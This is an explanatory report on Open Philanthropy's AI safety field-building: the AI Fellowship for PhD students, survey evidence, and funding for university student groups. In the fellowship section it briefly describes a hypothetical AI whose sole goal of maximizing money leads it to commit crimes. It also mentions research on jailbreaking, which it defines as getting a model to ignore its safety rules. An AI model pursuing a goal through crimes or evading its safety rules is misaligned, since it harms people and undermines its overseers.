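# Open Philanthropy's programs for growing the AI safety field: the AI Fellowship, university groups and career support

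## The funder and its case for paying people to enter AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Its largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Besides funding research, the organization has since 2018 supported doctoral students, student groups, training programs and individuals changing careers. It calls this support capacity building, which means bringing people into a field, training them and connecting them with each other. Others call it field-building.

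### The organization and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On November 18, 2025, it announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving and planned to work for more donors. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, for causes that include malaria, housing and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures is still its main source of money. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

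Open Philanthropy channels much of its spending on people through a team called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which concentrates on AI and biological threats. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe, possibly irreversible harm to humanity worldwide. The team's former name was "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The old name fits how many people came to AI safety before 2023, which was through effective altruism. Newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. By 2025 the team had made over 1,270 grants worth more than $440 million.

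Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

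These totals cover far more than capacity building. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, which is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by Asya Bergal of the capacity-building team that was online by mid-March 2026, gives the nearest figure for capacity building's share. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. That would be a little over two-fifths of the $351 million, but the team also funds some work outside AI, so this share is only approximate.

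### From a grant to a lower risk

A program's theory of change is the series of steps by which it is supposed to produce its intended effect. The theory here starts from a shortage of people working on the risks of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI that changes civilization at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A program is meant to reach able people and lead some to enter the field who otherwise would not have, and their work should then make a catastrophe less likely. If any of these steps fails, the money has no effect.

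The field was short of people when the funder started. Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that the capacity-building team funds. But small numbers justify recruiting only if the field's main constraint is a lack of people. Berger recalled that the funder lacked both talent and strategic clarity in the early years, so a recruit had little established work to join. By early 2025 the technical safety team had concluded that the main constraints were money and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research directions.

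Talent here means particular people more than headcount. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but few of them have what the employer is looking for, and those few tend to get several offers. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications in a single round, but the institute that runs it found only a few qualified candidates for a job helping to run the fellowship. The field-building organizations Kairos and Constellation estimated that about 2,000 research fellows would train in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows of other kinds. A program may therefore do much more by finding a rare manager or founder than by adding to the many aspiring researchers.

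Some people who go through a program may have entered the field anyway, so enrollment figures do not show the program's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours offers an estimate of this effect for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's staff of seven would have produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, however, and the estimate is proportional to it, so at 2% the courses would account for about 20 careers.

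Finally, the new entrants' work has to do more good than whatever they gave up for it. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with long experience in public health or in feeding the homeless should switch to AI. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that the funder has no single theory of change for making AI go well, and that it spreads its grants over work that seems useful in many possible futures. Some recruits may also do harm. Bergal's examples are people who misrepresent the field's ideas to the public, put off potential allies, or gain influence and misuse it. Critics add people who go on to advance AI capabilities. Bergal thinks the good has substantially outweighed the harm, but this is a personal overall judgment, and the post contains no tally to support it.

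### The multiplier argument

Bergal argues that persuading an equally talented friend to take up safety work for life is probably better than spending the same time on safety work yourself. Persuading the friend would add a whole career to the field while taking little time from your own, almost doubling your lifetime impact. Bergal acknowledges that this multiplier argument assumes that the direct work you give up is not exceptionally valuable and that persuading people of similar talent is feasible.

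Bergal has intuitions about the value of the work given up but says no rigorous method supports them. In 2021 Bergal split the working week between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants, then moved entirely to capacity building, judging that team to be several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks the gap has since narrowed because opportunities in technical research have improved, but still believes that many of the marginal hires at large safety organizations would achieve more by founding or helping to build capacity-building organizations.

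Four people outside the team gave supporting comments for the post. Two work at Coefficient Giving and two at Redwood Research, a laboratory Coefficient Giving funds, so their agreement is weak evidence. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, was more guarded than Bergal. He thought people able to start such organizations should strongly consider it, but did not know how many of the hires had that ability.

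### The 2023 survey

Survey data support the premise about persuasion. In 2020 and again in 2023, the capacity-building team surveyed people working on global catastrophic risks, or fairly likely to do so, to find out whether programs could reliably redirect careers or whether careers depended too much on chance. The 329 respondents in 2023 included employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and capacity-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, which could be anything, including a partner or curiosity.

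Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The most common answers, and a few of the less common ones, were:

| Influence among a respondent's top four | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 11% | 37 |
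| Writing by Will MacAskill, a philosopher of effective altruism | 5% | 17 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% | 14 |
| MATS, a research training program | 2% | 6 |

Bergal lists several reasons to treat the results with caution. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organizations, which were likely to supply people they had influenced. Respondents also knew who was asking, and may have thought of the funder's grantees first. The team sorted the answers into categories by hand. The results mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was very new, so its low figure is weak evidence of its influence now. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

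Nearly everyone in the sample was already in the field or close to it, so the survey could not show how many people went through the same groups and conferences and then did something else. People who listed a program among their top four influences might also have made the same choice without it. The same career can appear in several rows of the table, so adding the rows would count it more than once. The survey supports the narrower claim that many people who work on these risks remember funded programs as important to their choice. That counts against the idea that careers are pure chance, but it does not show how many extra people entered the field per dollar, which a grantmaker would need to know to compare capacity building with research.

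Bergal also asked nine people in the field, whom she describes as somewhat cherry-picked, how they got there. Their answers help separate two effects that the survey combines, since a program can create a career or speed one up. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organization Apollo Research, said it "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS, where he developed his research plan and met early colleagues. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought the people around the Oxford student group had led her to take a serious interest in AI safety perhaps six months sooner. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker there and one of the four supporting commenters, said he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but much more slowly. The simple form of the multiplier argument counts only the careers a program creates.

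### If only a few years remain

A recruit's work takes years to justify the cost of recruiting them, and the funder suspects that few years are left to prepare for transformative AI. Oehlsen wrote for Coefficient Giving that it could arrive within the next few years, and that people who had taken this possibility seriously looked increasingly correct. In a 2026 advertisement for grantmakers, Coefficient Giving said there were "quite plausibly only a few years" left to prepare.

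An invented example shows how this affects the multiplier. Suppose a staff member spends a year bringing two people into the field, one of whom would have come anyway, and training takes a year. If the next ten years matter, the program gains nine working years. If only the next three matter, it gains two. The staff member could have spent that year on direct work, so the advantage shrinks from 9:1 to 2:1. In the three-year case, it disappears if the newcomer is half as productive as the staff member.

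The result is just as sensitive to the counterfactual effect. If that effect is the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot, two recruits amount to a fifth of an extra person. They add 1.8 working years over ten years but only 0.4 over three, which is less than the staff-year used to recruit them. A program can make up for this with volume. BlueDot's assumed 100 careers since 2021 come to roughly three per staff-year, even if its team of seven was always that large. The value of speeding up a career also depends less on the time horizon than the value of creating one, because someone who starts useful work six months early adds half a working year over either three years or ten.

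The funder replies that training is often quick. When asked in the comments whether short timelines should shift effort toward direct work, Bergal, posting as abergal, said they matter somewhat for programs aimed at high-school students. Bergal added that in many other cases, including some university students, people had begun useful work less than a year after getting engaged, so most capacity building would still look very good. In the invented example, cutting the training to six months raises the three-year gain from 2 to 2.5 working years. A recruit who first needs four years of study would add six working years over ten years and none over three.

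The turnaround time depends on the starting point used, and Bergal gives no distribution of times. Hobbhahn received a book on AI risk in his first week of university in 2015 and began safety research in 2022. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, came across the relevant online communities at 14 and took his first safety internships after his degree. By contrast, Max Nadeau, now at Coefficient Giving, went to a workshop while in college, received an offer to teach at a machine-learning bootcamp with three weeks to learn the material, and turned that into an internship. Programs that recruit people who are already interested can work as quickly as in Nadeau's case, but programs that introduce people to the subject may have to wait much longer for results.

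Another commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, a problem that fast training might not solve. That would be a reason to put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. The number of working years in the example would be the same, but they would be worth less. Someone replied that most of the good people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand the situation, and little from research. The commenter who raised the problem granted that it applies much less to policy and communications. If the commenter is right, the problem favors the non-research roles that training programs were already neglecting.

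Oehlsen instead saw the shortage of time as a reason to spend sooner. Organizations need months or years to hire and make plans, and she expected a wave of new donors, so money spent on growing the field now should be worth more than the same money two years later. Coefficient Giving also plans for more than one timeline. Since 2025, Claire Zabel has led a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams spread their work across shorter and longer timelines. A funder who thought the three-year and ten-year cases equally likely would expect the program in the example to yield 5.5 working years, 4.5 of them from the ten-year case.

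## The AI Fellowship for PhD students, 2018 to 2022

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, one of the earliest of these programs, funded doctoral students in AI and machine learning. Because a doctorate commonly takes five years or more, it was one of the funder's slowest ways of adding people to the field. Open Philanthropy chose one class of fellows each year from 2018 to 2022, then paused the program. According to Open Philanthropy's current figures, the fellowship supported 40 fellows and cost about $8.7 million.

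### What fellows received

The last published terms, in Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, were a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs each year, plus tuition and fees. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD and could be renewed. Excluding tuition and fees, a student selected just before starting the PhD would therefore receive $250,000 over five years, and one entering the fourth year would receive $100,000. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) advertised the same amounts to graduate students in California, and Asya Bergal repeated them a year later.

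PhD students in any country and any year of study could apply, as could undergraduates who expected to start a PhD. The award came with few conditions. Fellows could change their research topic, take the money to another research group or university, or defer it during an internship. Open Philanthropy did not require internships, limit where fellows could do them or restrict the intellectual property from fellows' research. If fellows wanted to leave academia and work independently, Open Philanthropy promised to do its best to keep supporting them.

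### How the funder chose

Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. Two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Bergal, read the statements with outside advisers who were machine learning researchers. Applicants were told not to treat the two staff members as experts in any particular discipline, although both knew the field in general terms.

The statement had to explain what the applicant wanted to study, why, and how it related to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Applicants could make a good case by proposing research that Open Philanthropy already considered valuable, or by reasoning carefully about how other research related to the risks. Open Philanthropy thought a student's motivations and reasoning could be more informative than their immediate plans, which were not binding. It also considered every applicant for its separate early-career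 grants.

The suggested topics centered on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems become much more capable than the designers. To choose topics, the funder imagined that developers would build very powerful systems with current methods, asked how those systems might go wrong, and looked for research that could help. Most of the topics fell into three groups:

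- Reward learning is about teaching a system a goal that is too complex to write down. A system whose only goal is to maximize the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do so.
- Reliability is about making a system behave as intended in situations unlike its training, including ones that an attacker has designed to mislead it.
- Interpretability is about inspecting the inner workings of a trained model to understand why it makes the decisions it does.

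Applicants could propose something else. The funder aimed to support a few excellent researchers and let them decide which research mattered most. That approach made sense in a young field where the funder, by its chief executive's later account, lacked strategic clarity. It also meant that fellows could keep the money if they decided that other work was more important or just more interesting.

The second aim was to build a community among the fellows. *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2018 class, described plans for one or two gatherings a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers. The announcements up to 2021 repeated this plan. The 2022 announcement kept the aim of building a community but did not mention gatherings.

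### From long-term impacts to catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy chose the 2018 class for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI. In the October 2020 call that UCSB GradPost published, it instead sought students interested in making good outcomes from transformative AI more likely, and welcomed any research topic within AI. In its last published criteria, it narrowed this to an interest in research that makes advanced AI less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk. A student who wanted to study AI's effects on employment over several decades would easily have met the first of these interest criteria, but probably not the last.

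The wording changed unevenly. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a call for applications sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Bergal (2021) still asked for an interest in long-term, large-scale impacts. The announcement of the 2022 class also used the 2018 wording. It is therefore unclear whether Open Philanthropy chose any class under the narrowest criteria.

The fellows' interests did shift, however. The funder published a short profile of each fellow when they were selected. The word "alignment", or a related form such as "aligned", appears in none of the seven profiles from 2018, one of eight from 2019, one of ten from 2020, one of five from 2021 and seven of eleven from 2022. This is a crude measure, partly because the term was becoming more common. The count also misses people such as Tan Zhi-Xuan, a 2021 fellow who worked on inferring human goals and values.

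The profiles show a similar change. The 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier, who modeled how people acquire language. Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. This is research on making AI more capable, although his profile also mentioned an interest in its risks. The 2022 class included Erik Jenner, who wanted alignment techniques that could scale to arbitrarily powerful systems, and Lauro Langosco, whose main interest was alignment.

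Open Philanthropy was more explicit about safety in a smaller program. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers over two years, or roughly $40,000 per person per year. The money was for tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. The stated purpose was to grow the field of technical AI safety by supporting qualified, "value-aligned" researchers early in their careers. "Value-aligned" here roughly means sharing the funder's aims.

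### Five classes and what they cost

The table uses the funder's current figures. Amounts are estimated five-year totals, because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. Acceptance rates for the first three classes are upper limits, because the funder reported only "more than" a certain number of applicants.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Estimated cost | Cost per fellow |
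|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All | 40 | | | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

Other records differ for two of the classes. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,135,000 for the 2018 class, $110,000 less. That is probably an early estimate, because the University of Oxford also reported about $1.1 million when one of its students won.

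Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million for 2021. Open Philanthropy now lists four fellows and $1.0 million, but still profiles five people. It has not explained the difference, but one of the five may have declined the award or given it up early, which would explain why the total fell while the cost per fellow hardly changed. With five fellows, the acceptance rate would have been 1.3%.

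The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but Open Philanthropy kept the classes small. In the last published terms, it expected to support three to eight people a year. A shortage of applicants therefore does not explain why the 2021 class was the smallest. Open Philanthropy may have found fewer people who met its standard, or more of those it chose may have declined the fellowship.

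The cost per fellow varied mostly with where fellows studied and how long they had left. The 2019 class was the most expensive. Seven of its eight members were at Stanford, Berkeley or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where tuition is high, and at least four were in the first two years of a PhD or about to start. Three of the seven fellows in the 2018 class were at Oxford or ETH Zurich. That class averaged $178,000 per fellow, which at the later rates would cover only about three and a half years of stipend and research money, and no tuition.

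The 2022 class looks cheap partly because five of its eleven members had also won fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally. If the $1.84 million covers only Open Philanthropy's share, it equals eight and a half full awards of about $216,000 each, which is almost exactly the average for the whole program. Adam Gleave, another member of the class, was already in his fifth year, so he had little time left to receive funding under the standard terms.

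### Where fellows went

The funder's profiles describe fellows as they were when it selected them, and it has not published a tally of their later careers. Four later careers illustrate how hard such a tally would be to make:

- Aditi Raghunathan (2018) became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, her research is on AI systems that keep working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Her papers include work on attacks against AI agents and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.
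- Chris Maddison (2018) became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Maddison, in *Chris J. Maddison*, describes plans to build AI for medicine and biology and to study how capabilities emerge as models train.
- Felix Berkenkamp (2018) went to the Bosch Center for AI as a research scientist. Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* includes safe exploration among his fields, which means keeping a system within set limits while it learns by trial and error.
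- Dami Choi (2020) joined Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

Choi's job is the clearest case of AI safety work. Raghunathan's research also counts if the term includes making today's systems robust, although the examples Schmidt Sciences gives are self-driving cars and medical predictions rather than catastrophes. Berkenkamp's field has safety in its name but is mainly about physical systems such as robots. Maddison's research is mostly academic work outside safety, and some of it may make AI more capable. One of the four is a safety researcher under a strict definition, and three are under a generous one. Four people out of 40 are far too few to estimate a proportion for the whole program.

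The three 2018 fellows on this list stayed fairly close to the interests they had when they were selected. Raghunathan was already working on provably reliable machine learning, Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely, and Maddison on the mathematical tools behind flexible models. Maddison was also already a research scientist at DeepMind. This is what one would expect if the fellowship supported their existing plans without changing them much.

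### What the money changed

Strong PhD students in machine learning usually have other ways to pay for their studies, and several fellows had other awards. Raghunathan also held a Google PhD fellowship, and Lydia Liu, a 2019 fellow, held a Microsoft one. Ruth Fong, from the 2018 class, thanked both the Rhodes Trust and Open Philanthropy in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*. Open Philanthropy encouraged students who already had funding to apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them. For those students, any effect of the fellowship had to come mainly from the freedom to choose their own work, the other fellows or the prestige of the award.

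The Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows* describes a stricter rule, under which the institute offers fellowships to people already doing a PhD only if they would not otherwise have funding to work on the most extreme risks from AI. This makes the money more likely to change what a student works on. If the institute would otherwise have paid in full for the five fellows it shared with Open Philanthropy in 2022, the direct effect of Open Philanthropy's half was to save the institute money.

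The move toward applicants who already cared about alignment had a similar drawback. Three members of the 2022 class had worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at Berkeley, before their selection. Choosing people like that should raise the share of alumni who work in safety research, because they are more likely to stay in the field, but many of them would probably have stayed anyway. A student with no such history is a riskier choice, but the fellowship has more room to change that student's career. A high share of alumni in safety could therefore be due more to good selection than to the program's effect.

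The cost of each additional career depends heavily on this effect. If the fellowship made each of the 40 fellows 10 percentage points more likely to work on safety, it produced the equivalent of four extra careers, at about $2.2 million each. At 50 percentage points, it produced 20, at about $440,000 each. Both percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out staff time. It also leaves out any better or faster research by people who would have worked on safety anyway, which may have been the main benefit for the later classes.

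Open Philanthropy could have narrowed this range by comparing the fellows' later work with that of applicants who had only just missed selection. The first four rounds drew more than 1,130 applications, and the funder knew which applicants had come close. The fellows would still have been somewhat stronger on average, so the comparison would have been imperfect. Open Philanthropy has not published one.

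### The pause

Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications after the 2022 class, which Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* dates to April of that year. In an undated notice, it told applicants that the fellowship would not accept applications "this year" and was "on pause until further notice". It gave no reason there and does not appear to have published one elsewhere. Under an existing award, a 2022 fellow who started a PhD that autumn would have funding until about the summer of 2027.

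The Future of Life Institute has since paused its own program too. It took applications until November 2025 but will take none in the fall of 2026, while it reconsiders the program's direction. Coefficient Giving now thinks there may be only a few years left to prepare for transformative AI, which would be one reason not to restart a fellowship that pays for up to five years of study. But it has not linked that view to its own fellowship's pause, which may have begun well before it was stating the view so strongly.

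## Funding for university student groups

In 2022, the year it chose its last class of AI fellows, Open Philanthropy began paying people to run university student groups. These groups hold discussions, talks and retreats, often for students who have not yet settled on a career. Open Philanthropy had some evidence that the groups worked, because many people whose careers it valued had given student groups part of the credit in a 2020 survey.

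### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy ran the survey between September and November 2020. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to know which efforts had helped people start work on problems that matter for the long-term future, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

Open Philanthropy limited the survey to people it invited. It asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, and whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. As a guide, advisers were asked to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep that person in the field. Some advisers worked at organizations covered by the survey. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded, a very high rate for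 a survey that took about three hours. Each respondent received $200 or chose a charity to receive it.

Respondents rated how much each of 34 influences, such as organizations, books and local groups, had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for the three degrees of hindrance. It then calculated each influence's share of the points with all respondents counted equally, and again with each person's points multiplied by a confidential guess at the value of their career. In the second calculation, a few people counted for much more than the rest.

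Respondents named 66 effective altruism (EA) groups, and 155 respondents had had some contact with one. Open Philanthropy divided the credit for all these groups as follows:

| Groups | Share, all respondents equal | Share, weighted by career value |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| University groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

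University groups received about 65–75% of the credit given to all EA groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received about 40–55%. These four universities' groups may have led partly because they had existed for much longer than some other groups, which started in 2016 or later, and Rose thought most of the effects in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. Some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so organizing may have benefited them more than ordinary membership would have.

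EA groups as a whole received only 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to sources connected with effective altruism, which puts student groups at about 4–5%. EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents named the most important factors in their lives without a list, but fourth or seventh when respondents used the list of 34. Rose had no clear explanation for the difference and advised giving the measures about equal weight. University groups also came first in the funder's 2023 survey, which likewise used an open question.

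A more serious problem, which the 2023 survey shared, is that nearly all the respondents had joined the field. Suppose two groups each bring ten people into the field, but one also puts off 30 students who would otherwise have joined later. The two groups would score the same, because none of the 30 would have been surveyed. The negative ratings do not solve this, since they came from people who had stayed despite a bad experience. The survey is therefore poor evidence about the groups' net effect.

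### Two fellowships for organizers

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups and runs conferences, paid organizers through its own program until 2022. Open Philanthropy replaced that program with two fellowships, and Bergal and Zabel explained the change in a post that summer.

The University Group Organizer Fellowship paid for organizers' time and for expenses such as food, posters and retreats. It was open to groups at universities worldwide, on subjects including effective altruism, AI safety, forecasting and rationality (the study of how to reason and decide well). Under Open Philanthropy's later terms, a group could usually get $2,000 to $40,000 a year for expenses. Full-time organizers in the United States started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, but most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less, largely students. Open Philanthropy offered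 no mentoring and referred organizers to the Centre for Effective Altruism and others for that.

Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship was for a small number of people early in their careers, including full-time organizers. It offered at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development and, in the United States, $14,050 for health insurance. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for group expenses. One such fellow could cost about $224,000 in a year, slightly more than the average AI fellow cost over the whole award. Open Philanthropy closed the program in September 2023, having concluded that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases.

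Asya Bergal mainly looked for organizers who were truth-seeking and open-minded, understood their group's subject or knew the gaps in their understanding, cared about the group, and were not highly off-putting. She considered ambition only a secondary advantage. An ambitious organizer reaches more students, so one who misrepresents the ideas can put off more of the promising ones. Bergal also preferred a group with a small core of members who had serious discussions to one that put most of its effort into attracting more people. When a reader asked whether she would rather improve organizers' truth-seeking or their ambition, she chose truth-seeking and said it was not a close call, partly because EA organizers had recently had a big push towards ambition.

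This policy addressed the harm that the 2020 survey could not measure. Bergal accepted that her fears might be overblown, since students who meet a weak organizer may get involved later anyway. In that case, Open Philanthropy should have funded more people. She also thought the bar might be too low.

By the time of the post, Open Philanthropy had directly assessed 78 organizers and offered funding to 47 (60%). The AI Fellowship, whose awards were much larger, accepted a far smaller share of its applicants. Bergal was willing to relax the standard for organizers who worked behind the scenes, had stronger co-organizers, or lived far from existing EA communities, where a better organizer was unlikely to appear soon.

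### Groups on AI safety itself

Zabel wanted to fund groups about AI safety as well as groups about effective altruism (EA). Most people then working on long-term risks had come to the work through EA's philosophical arguments, and they had built a recruiting system that led others through the same arguments. Zabel thought that someone who first learned of the risks from strong empirical evidence would probably have raised awareness directly among the relevant people instead.

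The direct route requires less persuasion, because most people already think human extinction would be terrible and organizers need only persuade them that it is a realistic danger. This route also suits students who care about AI but have little interest in comparing charities, and it lets organizers run a group on the subject they know best. Zabel added that an AI safety group could pay its organizers well without seeming hypocritical, because people associate AI with high salaries and EA with spending money where it does the most good for the poor.

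The 2020 survey offered little support for this plan because only a few of the 66 groups focused on a specific subject such as AI safety. Bergal presented the plan as an experiment worth trying because so few such groups existed. Since then, the shift away from effective altruism as the main way into AI safety has favored the plan.

### What higher pay would have to achieve

Zabel defended generous pay with a hypothetical example in which raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. An average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Zabel was "pretty confident" that the raise would then be worthwhile, leaving aside risks such as bad publicity.

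Zabel did not calculate the cost, so this estimate is not Open Philanthropy's. If an organizer works 10 hours a week for 30 weeks, the extra $15 an hour comes to $4,500 a year. If each raise increases the chance of a very strong group by five percentage points, Open Philanthropy would have to give 20 organizers the raise to expect one additional very strong group for a year, at a cost of $90,000. That assumes one paid organizer per group. If each group had three and all of them needed the raise to produce the same effect, the cost would be $270,000.

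Under the more favorable of the two invented assumptions in the previous section, the AI Fellowship cost about $440,000 per additional career in AI safety. To match that, a very strong group would have to bring one more person into the field every five years than an average group does. That seems easy for a group with twice as many strong members, even though undergraduates are further from starting a career than doctoral students are.

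The assumed effect of five percentage points is harder to defend. Zabel cited large differences in success between groups, even at top universities, and reports that low pay had put off some promising people. But groups also differ in age, location and the students around them, which a raise would not change. If the true effect were one percentage point, each additional strong group would cost $450,000 and would have to add about one career every year.

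By December 2024, Open Philanthropy had lowered the pay it offered undergraduates in the United States to the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour. A commenter noted that an earlier version of its terms had offered more.

### The risks and the argument over stipends

The 2022 post named several ways the money could backfire. The first was that it might attract people who did not share the funder's goals. Zabel noted that an organizer's results are hard to measure and that someone who is only there for the money may leave abruptly or use the group for another purpose, but did not object to mercenary motives in themselves. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had more staff to check applicants, and that low pay also lost good organizers.

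Another risk was that paying students to run clubs would look frivolous. Zabel preferred explaining unusual decisions to avoiding them for fear of disapproval, and thought this had worked fairly well so far. Zabel also worried that the funder would give organizers too little support, because it had less staff time for them than CEA used to have. Zabel had no great answer to this, but was confident that the team would catch up or help others do the work.

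Two years later, Open Philanthropy changed its mind about how paying student organizers looked. In December 2024, it announced that it would stop offering stipends to undergraduates at both AI safety and EA groups (Rose, 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*). In its surveys, funded organizers said that stipends increased their motivation, hours and effectiveness. The effect was substantial but not enormous, although some could not have organized without the money. Organizers also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some were reluctant to mention them. Rose thought that students who already had to explain unconventional ideas should not also have to defend being paid, but called the decision difficult. Graduate students could still receive stipends, because paying them is less unusual and their time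 is worth more on average.

Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of Open Philanthropy, replied that making less effective grants to look frugal wastes money. He also thought it would damage the groups' reputation, because an EA group would have to explain why its funder had compromised on the cost-effectiveness the group was meant to teach. Zach Stein-Perlman called this circular, arguing that if stipends drive students away, a funder that takes this into account is still trying to do the most good. Another commenter, David T, pointed out that paid organizers may do more than volunteers but not enough to justify the expense, and that nearly all other student societies rely on volunteers.

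Stein-Perlman is right that the decision was consistent with the funder's principles. Whether it was correct depends on how many students the stipends put off compared with how much extra work they paid for, and the published survey findings include no figures for either. The organizers were also judging their own effectiveness and had an interest in being paid.

Other critics worried more about who would be able to organize. After the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) explained what the changes meant for EA groups, a student who ran a group alone wrote that a part-time grant had been the most important factor in her being able to set it up. She feared that organizing would become an activity for students with money. Another commenter guessed that few applicants really needed the grants, but a third cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging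 14.5 hours a week. Under Rose's announcement, a commenter named Jason suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at normal campus wages. That would have reduced the cost and the awkwardness, and Rose did not explain in the post why Open Philanthropy did not choose it.

### Handing over the groups

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had granted organizers about $5.9 million, roughly two-thirds as much as it spent on the AI Fellowship. The money went to groups in more than 100 places, including Hanoi, Cape Town and Albuquerque. In the survey, a few elite universities had received most of the credit, so Open Philanthropy was spreading its money much more widely than past results alone would suggest. Its published total is not broken down by university.

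Under the December 2024 announcement, funding for EA groups also returned to CEA. Rose called Open Philanthropy an "okay home" for the program but not an excellent one. Small grants to students take a lot of attention, and CEA knew the organizers better because it already mentored them and ran retreats for them. CEA had already taken over the two full-time EA organizers Open Philanthropy was funding. CEA did not restore part-time stipends, saying it lacked the capacity for the moment and would study the question.

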